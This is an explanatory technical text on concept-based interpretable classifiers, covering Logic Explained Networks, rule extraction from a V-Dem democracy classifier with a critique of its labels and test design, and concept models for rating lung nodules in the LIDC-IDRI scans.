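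When each class has its own set of concepts, the rules for different classes can also contradict each other or leave cases undecided, as they do in that experiment. Under one rule, a patient recovers exactly when the records show no liver disease, no stroke and no cancer. Under the other, a patient does not recover exactly when there is cancer, or when the patient is old and received an abnormal amount of intravenous fluid on the first day. An old patient with abnormal fluids but none of the three illnesses satisfies both rules, while a young stroke patient without cancer satisfies neither. The network can still choose the class with the higher score, but a reader who has only the two rules has no scores to compare.

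### Logic Explained Networks

Ciravegna and colleagues describe a wider family of models, Logic Explained Networks, which also yield rules through this kind of truth table. Later papers count the entropy network as a member. Every model in the family takes concept values and returns class scores, all between 0 and 1.

The loss determines what kind of rule the network yields. Let y be 1 for members of a class and 0 for everyone else, and let f be the network's score. Minimising the sum of max(0, y − f) penalises only missed members, so the resulting rule should cover every member but may also cover outsiders. A network that always output 1 would have zero loss, so training needs a further constraint. Minimising max(0, f − y) instead gives a rule that should exclude outsiders but may miss members. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, penalises both mistakes and gives "exactly when"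 rules. Ciravegna and colleagues used it in all their experiments with labelled data.

They tested three designs, which differ mainly in what they prune, that is, remove.

Halfway through training, the ψ (psi) network prunes every unit to a fixed number of its strongest incoming connections, usually between two and nine. All units produce values between 0 and 1, and a strong L1 penalty applies throughout. Each unit is then simple enough to have its own small truth table. In the XOR example, one hidden unit might learn A ∧ ¬B, another ¬A ∧ B, and the output unit the OR of the two. Merging these small rules gives the final rule. The ψ network is the only design in the family that explains its inner units, but the heavy pruning makes it hard to train and limits what it can learn.

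The μ (mu) network prunes only inputs. For each concept, it measures the combined strength of the outgoing weights, divides by the largest such value and removes the concept if the result is below 0.5. This also happens halfway through training, so the network can adjust to the removal. Unlike in the entropy layer, a removed concept can no longer influence the answer. However, all classes in a network must share the surviving concepts, so for tasks with many classes, Ciravegna and colleagues train a separate small network for each class.

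The ReLU network prunes nothing permanently. Its name comes from its units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. For any one case, the units that output zero drop out and the rest only add and multiply. The whole network then reduces to a single weighted sum:

f(c) = σ(Ŵc + b̂),

where σ converts the result into a class score. The weights Ŵ show which concepts mattered in this case, and the explanation omits the weak ones. The network keeps its full capacity, but Ŵ can change from case to case. Explanations of similar cases may therefore name different concepts, and a rule for the whole class has to combine them.

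The hospital data show the drawbacks. Explanation accuracy in the table is the average F1 score of the rules, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a rule misses members of a class or includes cases from outside it. The row for the entropy network comes from Barbiero and colleagues, and the others come from Ciravegna and colleagues.

| Model | Model accuracy (%) | Explanation accuracy (%) | Terms in the rule | Fidelity (%) |
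|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ network | 77.2 | 49.5 | 20.6 | 51.6 |
| μ network | 80.0 | 71.8 | 15.8 | 88.4 |
| ReLU network | 80.1 | 70.3 | 39.5 | 75.6 |
| Entropy network | 79.1 | 66.9 | 3.5 | 79.1 |
| Decision tree | 77.5 | 69.2 | 66.6 | 100 |

The models' accuracies are within about three percentage points of one another, but their rules differ much more. The entropy network's rules are by far the shortest, though they identify the true classes less accurately than the μ network's rules and match their own network's predictions less often. The decision tree has perfect fidelity because its rules are the model, but they run to 67 terms.

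The ψ network's problem is clearest on a simpler task, telling odd digits from even ones in images of handwriting. The network classified 99.8% of the digits correctly, but its rules had an explanation accuracy of only 66%. Much of what it had learned was lost in extracting the rules, probably because they round the output of every hidden unit to 0 or 1 and the errors add up.

In one task, Ciravegna and colleagues had the networks sort digits into two groups without specifying which groups to find. The concepts included the digits themselves as well as "odd" and "even". All three designs separated odd digits from even ones almost perfectly, but only the ψ network consistently explained the groups using just "odd" and "even".

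Short rules can also depend on unstated facts about the data. One of the μ network's best rules classifies a digit as even exactly when it is not 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. This works because every image shows exactly one digit, but the rule would also classify a blank image as even. The entropy network's rule would not, because it lists each even digit together with the absence of the other nine, which takes 50 terms.

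### Rules at every level

In the cascade introduced earlier, the outputs of one Logic Explained Network are the input concepts of the next. The same procedure extracts rules at each level, so a reader can see the rule behind any broad concept that led to the decision.

We can also combine rules from neighbouring levels. Suppose the upper rule is that a country is a democracy when its elections are clean and its citizens can organise freely. If the lower rule is that elections are clean when the election authority is independent and the voter roll is accurate, we can replace "clean elections" in the upper rule with those two conditions. Once we replace every higher-level concept this way, we can explain the decision using only the lowest-level concepts.

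Such combined rules grow quickly. If an upper rule has three conditions and each can be met in two ways, the rule written out in full has 2³ = 8 conjunctions. Errors can also accumulate. If the rule for each of the three conditions matches its network in 90% of cases, and the mismatches are independent, all three match in only 73%. The combined rule can also differ from the networks because it passes on only true or false, whereas the upper network receives unrounded values from the lower one.

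Ciravegna and colleagues point out that a ψ network is in effect a cascade inside a single model. Unlike an ordinary cascade, it has hidden units with no names, so a reader has to merge the units' rules before the rules make sense.

### What thresholding loses

Two cases with different concept values can have the same truth values. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9), which both become (0, 1). This does no harm if the network treats the two cases alike, but it matters when the degree of a concept affects the decision.

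Thresholding can discard information needed to classify a country, as V-Dem's electoral democracy index shows. A country that scores 0.55 on all five components has an index of 0.30, and one that scores 0.95 on all five has an index of 0.86. The indices fall on opposite sides of 0.5, but thresholding the components at 0.5 makes all five concepts true for both countries. No rule over those truth values can separate the two, however good the network is. Thresholding also makes truth values sensitive to small changes, since a component that rises from 0.49 to 0.51 switches from false to true.

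Barbiero and colleagues suggest splitting a concept into finer ones. Ciravegna and colleagues did this with blood pressure, dividing it into five concepts from "very low" to "very high". Finer concepts preserve more information but make the rules longer, and someone has to decide where each range begins.

A model could also learn its own cut-offs, as decision trees do, but these are not always meaningful. In the odd-or-even task, the tree that Barbiero and colleagues trained tested whether the score for "nine" was below about 0.00002. A reader can understand "the image shows a nine" but would struggle to interpret that cut-off.

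Rounding may even help when concepts are either present or absent, because turning a predicted score of 0.7 into 1 removes most of the leakage the score can carry. The bird classifiers discussed later show how this leakage arises.

### How later work has used the method

Some researchers have applied these networks to new kinds of data with few changes. In *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022), Azzolin, Longa and colleagues used the entropy layer to explain graph neural networks, which classify objects made of connected parts, such as molecules. They left out the entropy penalty because their design already activates one concept at a time. *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes a μ network that explains classifications of tissue images. In malware detection, joining the most useful explanations of single cases into a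 rule for a whole class can produce a formula too complex to read, so *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks* (2024) distinguishes this raw formula from a more compact one.

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner, which makes the rule part of the prediction, so it doesn't have to be extracted afterwards. The model represents each concept by a truth value and an embedding, a list of numbers that holds more information. For each case, small networks use the embeddings to select which concepts belong in the rule and which of them to negate. The model then applies the rule to the truth values without rounding them. If the rule for "banana" is yellow ∧ ¬round, with yellow at 0.9 and round at 0.2, the output is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8.

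This design keeps the degrees of truth that thresholding discards, and the model computes each answer from the rule for that case. On the tasks where truth values alone held too little information, it ranked cases up to 25% better than other interpretable models. But the embeddings determine which rule applies, so information missing from the truth values can still affect the answer. To obtain a rule for a whole class, the model uses the 2021 procedure, which rounds the individual rules and joins them with "or". According to the 2023 paper, the result only approximates the model's overall behaviour.

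*CLMN* (2025) uses the same two decisions in language models, namely whether a concept is relevant and whether to negate it. It warns that a classifier using only the rules would perform badly because it would ignore much of the information in the text.

*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda et al., 2025) builds logical operations into the network itself. The model pairs concepts and learns which of 16 operations suits each pair. Training requires smooth functions, so the model replaces each operation with a formula. For XOR the formula is a + b − 2ab, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 when both inputs are 0 or both are 1. The model recovered a known XOR rule from artificial data. Trained on true bird attributes, it reached 64% accuracy, compared with 51% for a ψ network. The ψ network is the weakest design in its family, so this result is weak evidence of how the μ or entropy networks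 would compare. The final decision is also a weighted sum of many such operations, which is harder to read than one rule.

*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) is the work closest to the cascading idea. In a cascade, people assign concepts to levels in advance, but here the model learns the levels. It stores several rules for each concept, and these rules determine which concepts depend on which others. An ordering of the concepts prevents circular definitions. The model predicts the most basic concepts directly from the input and uses the rules to work out the others.

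Before applying a rule, the model rounds the predicted probability of each concept in the rule to true or false, with a threshold of 50%. Debot and colleagues say this also helps to prevent leakage. If someone corrects a basic concept, the change can spread to every concept that depends on it. In the researchers' tests, such corrections improved the remaining concept predictions far more than in a model that predicts each concept separately. People can inspect every stored rule, but a neural network chooses which one to apply in each case, partly using an embedding whose numbers don't correspond to named concepts.

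## What the two-stage democracy classifier showed

Barbiero and colleagues trained the democracy classifier on an earlier V-Dem release, which covered 202 countries from 1789 to 2020. Each case is one country in one year, with values for 483 indicators and 82 mid-level indices and a label that says whether the country was an electoral democracy. V-Dem had already computed the indices, so the researchers had true values at both levels without annotating anything themselves. The first stage, f₁, learned to predict the indices from the indicators, and the second, f₂, an entropy network, learned to predict the label from the indices.

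The classifier was tested by five-fold cross-validation, which divides the cases into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four.

For comparison, they trained three other models that produce rules: a decision tree, a Bayesian rule list, and the ψ network of Ciravegna and colleagues, which heavily prunes the connections of every unit. A Bayesian rule list is an ordered series of if-then statements in which the first statement that applies gives the answer. A statistical procedure searches for a list that fits the data well without being too long.

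### Accuracy and length of the rules

Barbiero and colleagues used six measures. Model accuracy is the share of test cases that the model classifies correctly. Explanation accuracy compares the extracted rules with the true classes, while fidelity compares them with the model's answers. Length is the number of terms in a rule. Consistency is how often the same concepts reappear in the rules from the five training runs. The last measure is the time needed to extract the rules.

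| Model | Model accuracy (%) | Explanation accuracy (%) | Terms in the rule | Fidelity (%) | Consistency (%) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy network | 94.5 | 89.9 | 3.1 | 90.9 | 46 | 0.6 seconds |
| Decision tree | 85.6 | 85.5 | 30.2 | 100 | 72 | 0.5 seconds |
| Bayesian rule list | 91.2 | 91.2 | 145.7 | 100 | 73 | 6.3 hours |
| ψ network | 89.8 | 67.1 | 5.4 | 69.7 | 38 | 104 seconds |

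An ordinary neural network without the entropy layer also reached 94.5%, so the layer did not reduce accuracy on this task. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 93.1%. The single tree made more than twice as many errors as the entropy network.

The most impressive result is how short the entropy network's rules are. They have about three terms, while the rule lists have nearly 150 and identify the true classes only about one point better. A person can read a three-term rule in a few seconds and compare it with what they know about a country. Few people would get through 150 terms, although a rule list has the advantage of being the model itself, so the explanation loses nothing.

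The entropy network's rules give a different answer from the network in about one case in eleven, and they are nearly five points less accurate. The explanation therefore leaves out part of what makes the network better than the rules. The mismatch is much larger for the ψ network, whose rules give a different answer in three cases out of ten.

High accuracy can be misleading when one class is much larger than the other. If three-quarters of the cases were undemocratic, a model that always answered "no" would be right 75% of the time, but its average F1 score would be only 43 because it would score zero on the democracies. The decision tree can be used to check for this because its rules always agree with the model. Its accuracy and average F1 score are almost identical, at 85.6 and 85.5. If three-quarters of the cases were in one class and the errors were split evenly between false positives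 and false negatives, an accuracy of 85.6% would give an average F1 score of about 81. The two classes were therefore probably similar in size, and the models did not get their results by favouring the larger one.

Some of the gap between the 46% and 73% consistency figures may reflect the length of the rules. Three-term rules with concepts chosen at random from the 82 would almost never name the same ones twice, so 46% is far above chance. A rule list that named half of the concepts would repeat about half of them by chance. Even so, retraining the entropy network on a slightly different set of countries and years would often produce a rule that names different concepts.

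### Two rules that can both be true

The rule for electoral democracies reads:

electoral democracy ↔ clean elections ∧ elected officials ∧ civil society participation.

Each condition is true if its index is at least 0.5. V-Dem's equal access index measures how evenly social groups, economic classes, and men and women share political power. The network has a separate rule for classifying a country as not an electoral democracy, and unequal access to power is a ground for that classification.

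Suppose a country scores 0.8 on clean elections, elected officials and civil society participation, but 0.3 on equal access because one ethnic group holds nearly all the important offices. It is an electoral democracy under the first rule, since it meets all three conditions, but not under the second, which it also satisfies. Both rules use "exactly when", and they cannot both be correct about this country.

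As with the hospital records, the two rules conflict because the procedure extracts each one separately, although the network gives a single answer. The six measures do not reveal the conflict. In the code that Ciravegna and colleagues released, for example, the function that tests a rule takes one target class at a time, so a rule can do well on its own class while conflicting with the other rule in a few hundred cases. Researchers could also report the share of cases that satisfy both rules and the share that satisfy neither.

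In this example, the first rule is closer to V-Dem's definition. Equal access belongs to V-Dem's egalitarian ideal of democracy, and the formula for electoral democracy doesn't use it. Countries that share power unequally often have dishonest elections too, which probably explains how the concept got into the second rule. Equal access may be a good predictor, but it doesn't explain what makes a country undemocratic in the electoral sense.

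### Comparing the rule with V-Dem's definition

*Unraveling 20th-century political regime dynamics using the physics of diffusion* (2024) explains that V-Dem's electoral democracy index follows political scientist Robert Dahl's idea of "polyarchy". The extracted rule contains two of the index's five components and leaves out expression, association and suffrage. It also includes civil society participation, which is not a component of the index.

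V-Dem measures participatory democracy with the participation index, which covers whether policymakers consult civil society organisations, how many people take part in those organisations, whether women can take part, and how much ordinary party members influence the choice of candidates. A country can have honest elections and a free press even if most citizens take no part in politics between elections.

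Under V-Dem's formula, a country that scores 0.9 on all five components has an electoral democracy index of 0.75, well above the 0.5 that observers tend to regard as the minimum. But if it scores 0.4 on civil society participation, the rule classifies it as undemocratic. Another country might score 1 on both suffrage and elected officials, 0.6 on clean elections, and only 0.4 on both expression and association because the government harasses journalists and obstructs opposition parties. Its index is only 0.35, but the rule classifies it as a democracy if its civil society participation is above 0.5.

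The two components in the rule constrain the index very little by themselves. If clean elections and elected officials are both exactly 0.5 and the other components are zero, the index is 0.09. If all five are perfect, it is 1. A country that meets the rule's two conditions could fall anywhere between these extremes. The rule can reach about 90% accuracy only because the components usually rise and fall together in real countries. For example, governments that allow honest elections mostly allow free newspapers too, so a country's score on the first is a good guide to its score on the second.

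This also suggests why civil society participation appears. Freedom of association partly concerns whether citizens can form organisations and whether the government represses them, and people seldom take part in organisations that the state forbids. The two indices therefore overlap, and the entropy penalty may have led the network to keep only one, perhaps chosen by chance. The consistency of 46% fits this explanation but does not prove it.

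The condition on elected officials probably decides few cases. Its index counts sham elections, so many autocracies meet the condition, and the clean elections condition has to exclude them. The elected officials condition is most likely to matter in countries such as nineteenth-century constitutional monarchies, where voters might choose a parliament fairly while the king appointed the government.

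The rule is still useful as a short, fairly accurate summary of which concepts separate V-Dem's democracies from its other regimes. But it is not a definition of democracy, and it does not show that a government could restrict the press without affecting whether the country is a democracy.

### The answer among the inputs

A classifier needs a yes-or-no label, but V-Dem's electoral democracy index is a continuous score. Our World in Data's *The ‘Varieties of Democracy’ data* contrasts it with schemes that classify each country as a democracy or not. The label therefore had to come from a cut-off on the index or from a scheme such as Regimes of the World. Barbiero and colleagues do not say which, and the guide to the released code does not explain it either.

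The label and the concepts come from largely the same expert answers. Clean elections therefore predict democracy in the classifier because they are part of how V-Dem defines it, so the result isn't independent evidence that clean elections make a country democratic.

A competing rule in the study shows the problem more plainly because it uses the multiplicative polyarchy index. This index is the product of the five components and makes up half of the electoral democracy index, so a model that receives it is given a large part of the answer. Fábrica de Datos Laborales' *Varietys of Democracy*, a guide to the variables for 1789 to 2020, gives the same formula for those years as V-Dem uses now. *vdem_simple*, a reduced version of the dataset, includes the product among the seven main indices "that measure democracy directly".

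We can work out how large. Let m be the multiplicative index, and suppose the label is "yes" when the electoral democracy index is at least 0.5. For a given m, the additive half of the formula is largest when a single component with a low weight, such as suffrage, accounts for the whole shortfall. Suffrage is then m and the others are 1, and the electoral democracy index is

½m + ½(7/8 + m/8) = 0.4375 + 0.5625m.

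This reaches 0.5 when m is 0.11, so any country with a lower m must be a "no". For values of m above 0.125, the additive half is smallest when the two components with low weights are perfect and the other three are equal. Each of those three is then the cube root of m, and the electoral democracy index is

½m + ½(¼ + ¾m^(1/3)).

This reaches 0.5 when m is about 0.27, so any country with a higher m must be a "yes". We need to know more about a country only if its m is between 0.11 and 0.27. Outside that range, m alone would determine the answer, apart from small differences due to the way V-Dem takes medians over many plausible values.

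This makes the accuracies in the table look strange. A decision tree chooses its own cut-offs, so it could have found one near 0.2 on the multiplicative index and made errors only within that band, yet it was wrong in 14% of cases. The networks should also have come close to 100%, since a fixed formula would connect their inputs with the label. The label may have come from another source, such as Regimes of the World, which also uses expert answers about whether elections were multiparty and fair. Or the models may have received indices predicted by f₁, which contained errors. The study's accuracy figures do not show which explanation is correct. If the label came from elsewhere, part of the error reflects differences between two definitions of democracy, but if f₁ caused the errors, the weak point is the stage that the rules do not explain.

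### Neighbouring years of the same country

Cross-validation is meant to show how a model performs on cases it has not seen. It is harder to ensure that the test cases are new with V-Dem than with photographs of birds or X-rays of different patients, because political institutions change slowly. For example, Norway in 1976 was almost the same as Norway in 1975.

If the researchers assigned country-years to the five parts at random, 96% of test cases would have the same country's previous or following year in the training data. Each of those years has a one-in-five chance of falling into the same part as the test case, so both do in only one case in 25. The classifier doesn't receive the country's name, but 483 indicators that barely change from year to year can identify a country just as well.

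Barbiero and colleagues do not report whether they kept all the years of a country in the same part of the data split. If they did not, the network's 94.5% accuracy may be a good estimate of how well it fills in a missing year, but too high for countries it has never seen or for years after 2020. The extracted rules use only three conditions, too few to memorise 202 countries, so their accuracy of about 90% would probably fall less than the network's when tested on new countries. Memorisation could also explain some of the accuracy gap between the network and its rules.

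A better division would put all of a country's data in either the training set or the test set. Another option is to train on the years up to, say, 1990 and test on later years. This would show whether the relation between the concepts and the label held across the wave of new democracies in Eastern Europe. A classifier could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

### The stage without an explanation

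Barbiero and colleagues extracted rules only from f₂. A user who asks why a country is not an electoral democracy can learn that its elections are not clean, but not why the classifier classified them as unclean.

V-Dem's documentation only partly fills the gap. According to V-Dem, eight indicators determine clean elections and four determine civil society participation. *Calculating Executive Constraints Indices*, a guide to a software package for such scores, reports that the index of elected officials has had 20 inputs since the eighth release. Under V-Dem's own structure, the three conditions in the democracy rule therefore rest on 32 of the 483 indicators.

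We do not know whether f₁ uses the same 32. It learned to predict the indices from all the indicators, many of which are correlated. It could have learned to estimate clean elections partly from media bias, since countries with biased media also tend to have dishonest elections. Its estimates might be accurate for most countries, but it would score a country with partisan newspapers and well-run elections too low. An official who read "elections not clean" would then look for a fault in the voting that doesn't exist.

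f₁ is useful as a test of the method, though it isn't needed to obtain the correct indices, which V-Dem already publishes. In most applications of layered concepts, nobody knows how the higher concept really depends on the lower ones. Here V-Dem explains how to calculate the indices, and for elected officials it gives an exact formula. If a rule extracted from f₁ for that index named five indicators, and all five were among the 20 that V-Dem uses, this would be good evidence that the method can recover a real hierarchy, because an indicator picked at random would be among the 20 only 4% of the time.

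### A stronger test on the same data

V-Dem's structure allows a much harder test than the one in the study. The first step would be to define the label explicitly, for example as an electoral democracy index of at least 0.5, and remove every concept that already contains the answer. Besides the index itself, this would mean removing the multiplicative and additive indices. It would also mean removing all of V-Dem's other high-level indices, because the electoral index enters each of them, according to *Study of the Diffusion Map method in the context of social science* (2025).

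The researchers would then know which concepts a correct explanation could include. *The principal components of electoral regimes* (2024) puts the number of variables used to calculate the electoral democracy index at over forty. Most of the 483 indicators would therefore be decoys, related to democracy but not used in the calculation. An explanation that included them would be wrong about what determines the label, even if it predicted the label well. Nothing in the published study distinguishes concepts that determine the label from those that merely accompany it.

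Interventions could separate the two. A country with 0.8 on all five components and on civil society participation has an electoral democracy index of 0.56. Lowering participation to 0.2 leaves the index unchanged, so the classifier's answer should stay the same, but the extracted rule's answer would change from "yes" to "no". Lowering freedom of expression to 0.2 instead reduces the index to 0.37, so the classifier's answer should change, but the rule would still give "yes". The same changes are also worth trying on the network, because it could respond differently from the rule.

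Comparing several methods on such cases would be fairer than comparing their average scores. The 150-term rule list might handle the unusual countries better than the three-term rule, in which case its extra terms would be of some use. It is equally possible that most of its terms involve decoys.

A test of this kind would still measure only agreement with V-Dem. To find out whether the rules describe democracy in a broader sense, researchers could keep V-Dem's indicators as inputs and take the label from another project, using one of the several outside measures of democracy that V-Dem includes in its dataset for such comparisons. The label would then no longer be calculated from the inputs, although experts on different projects may share the same opinions about a country.

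Some later research has looked for structure in V-Dem data without training a classifier to reproduce a label. *Study of the Diffusion Map method in the context of social science* uses the indicators under the electoral democracy index to examine a technique for summarising many variables by a few. *The principal components of electoral regimes* does something similar for the twentieth century, and its conclusion bears on the extracted rule. It found a trade-off between a country's capability to hold elections and its civil liberties, and so disputes the assumption, made by indices of democracy, that an improvement in any one feature makes a country more democratic.

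In the extracted rule, too, higher scores can only help a country to qualify. If the trade-off is real, countries with capable elections and weak civil liberties are a recognisable group, and they are among the countries that a rule without freedom of expression is most likely to misclassify. A classifier trained on V-Dem's label could not have learned the trade-off in its rule for that label, because every improvement raises a country's score in the formula behind the electoral democracy index. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the classifier would have reproduced the assumption that improvements always help.

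## Lung nodules rated by radiologists

LIDC-IDRI is a public collection of chest CT scans in which radiologists rated lung nodules, small masses of tissue that can be an early sign of cancer. They rated the nodules' appearance, which provides the concepts, and how likely the nodules were to be malignant, which provides the label. As in V-Dem's data, the same experts supplied the concepts and the label, but here no formula connects them.

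### How the radiologists rated nodules

The collection contains 1,018 scans from 1,010 patients, according to The Cancer Imaging Archive, which hosts it. Four experienced chest radiologists first read each scan independently. Each then reviewed their own marks alongside the anonymised marks of the other three and gave a final opinion, which did not have to match the others'.

For nodules of at least 3 mm, the radiologists rated eight visual concepts. Margin runs from 1 (poorly defined) to 5 (sharp), texture from 1 (non-solid) to 5 (solid), and sphericity from 1 (linear) to 5 (round). Spiculation describes spikes at the border, and lobulation describes rounded bulges. Subtlety is how hard the nodule is to spot. Internal structure and calcification have categories instead of degrees. For calcification, 1 to 5 stand for different patterns of calcium and 6 stands for none. The radiologists also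 rated malignancy from 1 (highly unlikely) to 5 (highly suspicious), where 3 means they could not decide.

A nodule's label can depend on how researchers handle these ratings. Suppose four radiologists rate a nodule's malignancy as 2, 3, 4 and 4. *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2018) averages the ratings to 3.25 and labels the nodule benign because the average is below 4. *MERA* (Lu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) takes the median, 3.5, and labels it malignant because the median is above 3. *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment* (Narayanan, 2026) drops the 3s and treats each remaining rating as a separate case, so the same nodule appears once as low-risk and twice as high-risk.

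V-Dem's correction for strict and lenient raters is not possible here, because the files do not show which radiologist read which scan. A nodule's average rating therefore depends partly on who read it.

The radiologists often disagreed or were unsure. *Relationship between pulmonary nodule malignancy and surrounding pleurae, airways and vessels* (2021) counts 1,839 nodules that more than one radiologist rated, and classifies 665 of them, over a third, as uncertain. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) measures agreement on where the nodules are and where their edges lie. The average was 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It fell when the method required a closer match between outlines, which suggests that radiologists disagree more about a nodule's extent than about its rough location. Radiologists who draw the edge differently are also likely to differ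 on concepts that describe it.

The participating sites also used inconsistent rating systems for spiculation and lobulation in about 100 of the first 399 cases released. Until March 2010, the documentation gave both scales in the wrong direction. Radiologists associate both concepts with cancer, so these errors affect some of the most useful evidence in the dataset.

### A network with concept outputs

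Shen and colleagues built a network that predicts five of the concepts as well as malignancy. They left out spiculation and lobulation because of the rating errors, and internal structure because nearly every nodule had the same value.

The network receives a cube of the scan, 40 mm on each side, centred on the nodule. Shared layers turn the cube into a set of image features. Five branches use these features to predict one concept each. The malignancy output receives the shared features and also values from an inner layer of every concept branch. If h(x) stands for the shared features and uⱼ(x) for the inner values of branch j, the prediction is

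ŷ = f(h(x), u₁(x), …, u₅(x)).

Here, f takes the image features as input, not the final concept predictions as in a concept bottleneck model. If a radiologist corrected "sharp margin" to "poorly defined margin", the malignancy score would therefore stay the same.

All parts learn together by minimising

(1/N) Σᵢ (Σⱼ λⱼ Lⱼᵢ + L_Mᵢ),

where i runs over the N training cases, Lⱼᵢ is the error on concept j, L_Mᵢ is the error on malignancy, and λⱼ sets how much each concept counts. Each error is a cross-entropy multiplied by the share of cases in the opposite class. About 88% of the cases have a solid texture, so an error on a solid nodule has a weight of 0.12 and an error on a non-solid one has a weight of 0.88. Without these weights, the network could reduce its loss by neglecting the rare class.

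Shen and colleagues compared this network with one that had the same structure but no concept branches. The ROC-AUC for malignancy was 0.856 with concepts and 0.847 without, a small difference that appeared in all four test parts. The network with concepts found 70.5% of the malignant nodules, while the one without found 66.8%. Both recognised 88.9% of the benign nodules.

The concept predictions were uneven:

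| Concept | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy if always guessing the larger class (%) | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification | 90.8 | 88.3 | 0.930 |
| Texture | 83.4 | 87.8 | 0.850 |
| Subtlety | 71.9 | 63.1 | 0.803 |
| Margin | 72.5 | 61.4 | 0.776 |
| Sphericity | 55.2 | 54.2 | 0.568 |

The network was less accurate on texture than always answering "solid" would have been, but its ROC-AUC of 0.850 shows that it had learned to tell the textures apart. The weights in the loss explain why it did not favour the common answer. It had learned almost nothing about sphericity, so a radiologist should ignore that part of any explanation.

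In one example, the network classified a nodule as benign and described it as round and solid, with a sharp margin, no calcification and high contrast with the surrounding lung. All five descriptions matched the radiologists' ratings, and Shen and colleagues note that they fit what doctors know about benign nodules. The network also correctly classified another nodule as benign, but got four of its five concepts wrong. That description can hardly be the reason for the classification, which the network could have reached from the shared features.

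### Newer models and how they are scored

*Hierarchical Vision Transformer with Prototypes for Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (Gallée, Beer and Götz, 2025) introduces HierViT, a model whose decision depends more closely on the concepts. HierViT has a separate branch for each of the eight concepts, and the malignancy output receives only what these branches produce. With each concept score, HierViT shows a heatmap and a prototype, a training image that illustrates the score.

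A prediction counts as correct if it is within one point of the radiologists' average rating. The table gives the share of correct predictions, with one average for the eight concepts. Proto-Caps is an earlier model from the same group.

| Model | Concepts (%) | Malignancy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HierViT | 95.0 | 94.8 |
| HierViT, trained without nodule outlines | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| HierViT, trained without concept ratings | – | 93.7 |
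| Proto-Caps | 92.4 | 93.0 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 94.2 | 91.6 |

This measure is lenient. A model that answered 3 for every nodule would be correct whenever the average was between 2 and 4. The measure also makes little sense for calcification, since a model that predicts central calcification (5) in a nodule with none (6) counts as correct. For internal structure, nearly 99% of the cases have the same value, so HierViT's 99.8% there means little.

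Training with concept ratings improved malignancy accuracy by 1.1 points, which is less than the typical variation of HierViT's results between test parts. Narayanan also compared networks with and without concept outputs for spiculation and lobulation, and obtained ROC-AUCs of 0.558 and 0.552 respectively. Both were barely better than guessing, so the comparison does not show whether concepts help. Together with the 0.009 gain that Shen and colleagues found, the results suggest that learning the concepts does not harm accuracy and may improve it slightly.

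HierViT's branches pass on lists of numbers instead of single scores, and these can contain more information about the image than the concept's name suggests. Gallée and colleagues could still correct a wrongly predicted concept by replacing its numbers with those of a typical prototype for the correct score. This raised malignancy accuracy to at most 95.6%, and most of the gain came from the first three concepts corrected. When the calcification prediction was wrong, the malignancy prediction was correct in only 53% of cases. The malignancy prediction may depend heavily on calcification, or the same images may be difficult for both predictions.

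Concept ratings are expensive because they require specialists. Trained with a tenth of the ratings, HierViT still reached 92.7% on concepts and 92.9% on malignancy. Lu and colleagues reduced the need for labels further by first training a network to group similar nodule images without ratings. A new nodule can then receive the labels of the most similar training nodules. With the 20 nearest neighbours, malignancy accuracy was 86.4% using all the labels and 87.1% using a tenth of them. Concept accuracies ranged from roughly 91% to 96% in both cases. These figures are not comparable with HierViT's, because Lu and colleagues predicted only benign or malignant and excluded nodules with a median rating of 3. Their malignancy predictor receives image features as well as the concepts, as in Shen and colleagues' network.

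### A test with six radiologists

*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such explanations help doctors. Six radiologists assessed 36 nodules with help from Proto-Caps. For a third of the nodules they saw only the model's malignancy score, for another third they also saw its concept scores, and for the rest they saw concept scores and prototypes. The model was wrong about half the nodules, far more often than in normal use, so that the researchers could study the effect of its mistakes.

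The radiologists were most accurate with the full explanation when the model was right, but the full explanation made them less accurate when it was wrong. Concept scores alone made little difference when the model was wrong. The radiologists' confidence in the wrong predictions also tended to rise as they saw more explanation. Still, five of the six found the concept scores rather helpful for judging malignancy.

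The size of these effects is uncertain because there were so few participants. The radiologists also had only a flat image of each nodule and no patient history, and Gallée and colleagues suspect that this made them easier to influence. But the result suggests that explanations in familiar terms can mislead. A doctor who reads "spiculated margin" next to a wrong diagnosis may find the diagnosis more convincing without checking whether the margin is spiculated.

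### Malignancy as an opinion

In all these tests on LIDC-IDRI, "correct" means that the model agreed with radiologists' ratings. The radiologists had no clinical information and assumed that every patient was a 60-year-old male smoker, as Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Re-thinking and Re-labeling LIDC-IDRI for Robust Pulmonary Cancer Prediction*. *NodMAISI* (2025) calls the resulting label "radiologist suspicion", which is more accurate than "malignancy".

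A radiologist who has learned that spikes suggest cancer will give a spiky nodule high ratings for both spiculation and malignancy. A network trained on those ratings will learn the connection whether or not spikes predict cancer in such nodules. Suspecting cancer may also make a radiologist quicker to see a ragged edge as spiculated. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work that accurately predicted malignancy ratings from the other ratings, without the images. We would expect this result if the raters based their malignancy ratings on the other concepts.

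Researchers could test part of this with the existing data by taking the concept ratings from one radiologist and the malignancy rating from another who read the same scan. If the connection between spiculation and malignancy became much weaker, some of that connection must come from individual raters making their own ratings consistent. Any connection that remained could still reflect what all radiologists learn in training.

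The Cancer Imaging Archive provides diagnoses for a limited set of the dataset's cases, some established by biopsy or surgery and others by two years without growth. The project has ended, so it will not collect more. Zhang and colleagues considered these diagnoses unsuitable for checking individual nodules and used a separate set of 180 solid nodules, half benign and half malignant, all with biopsy results.

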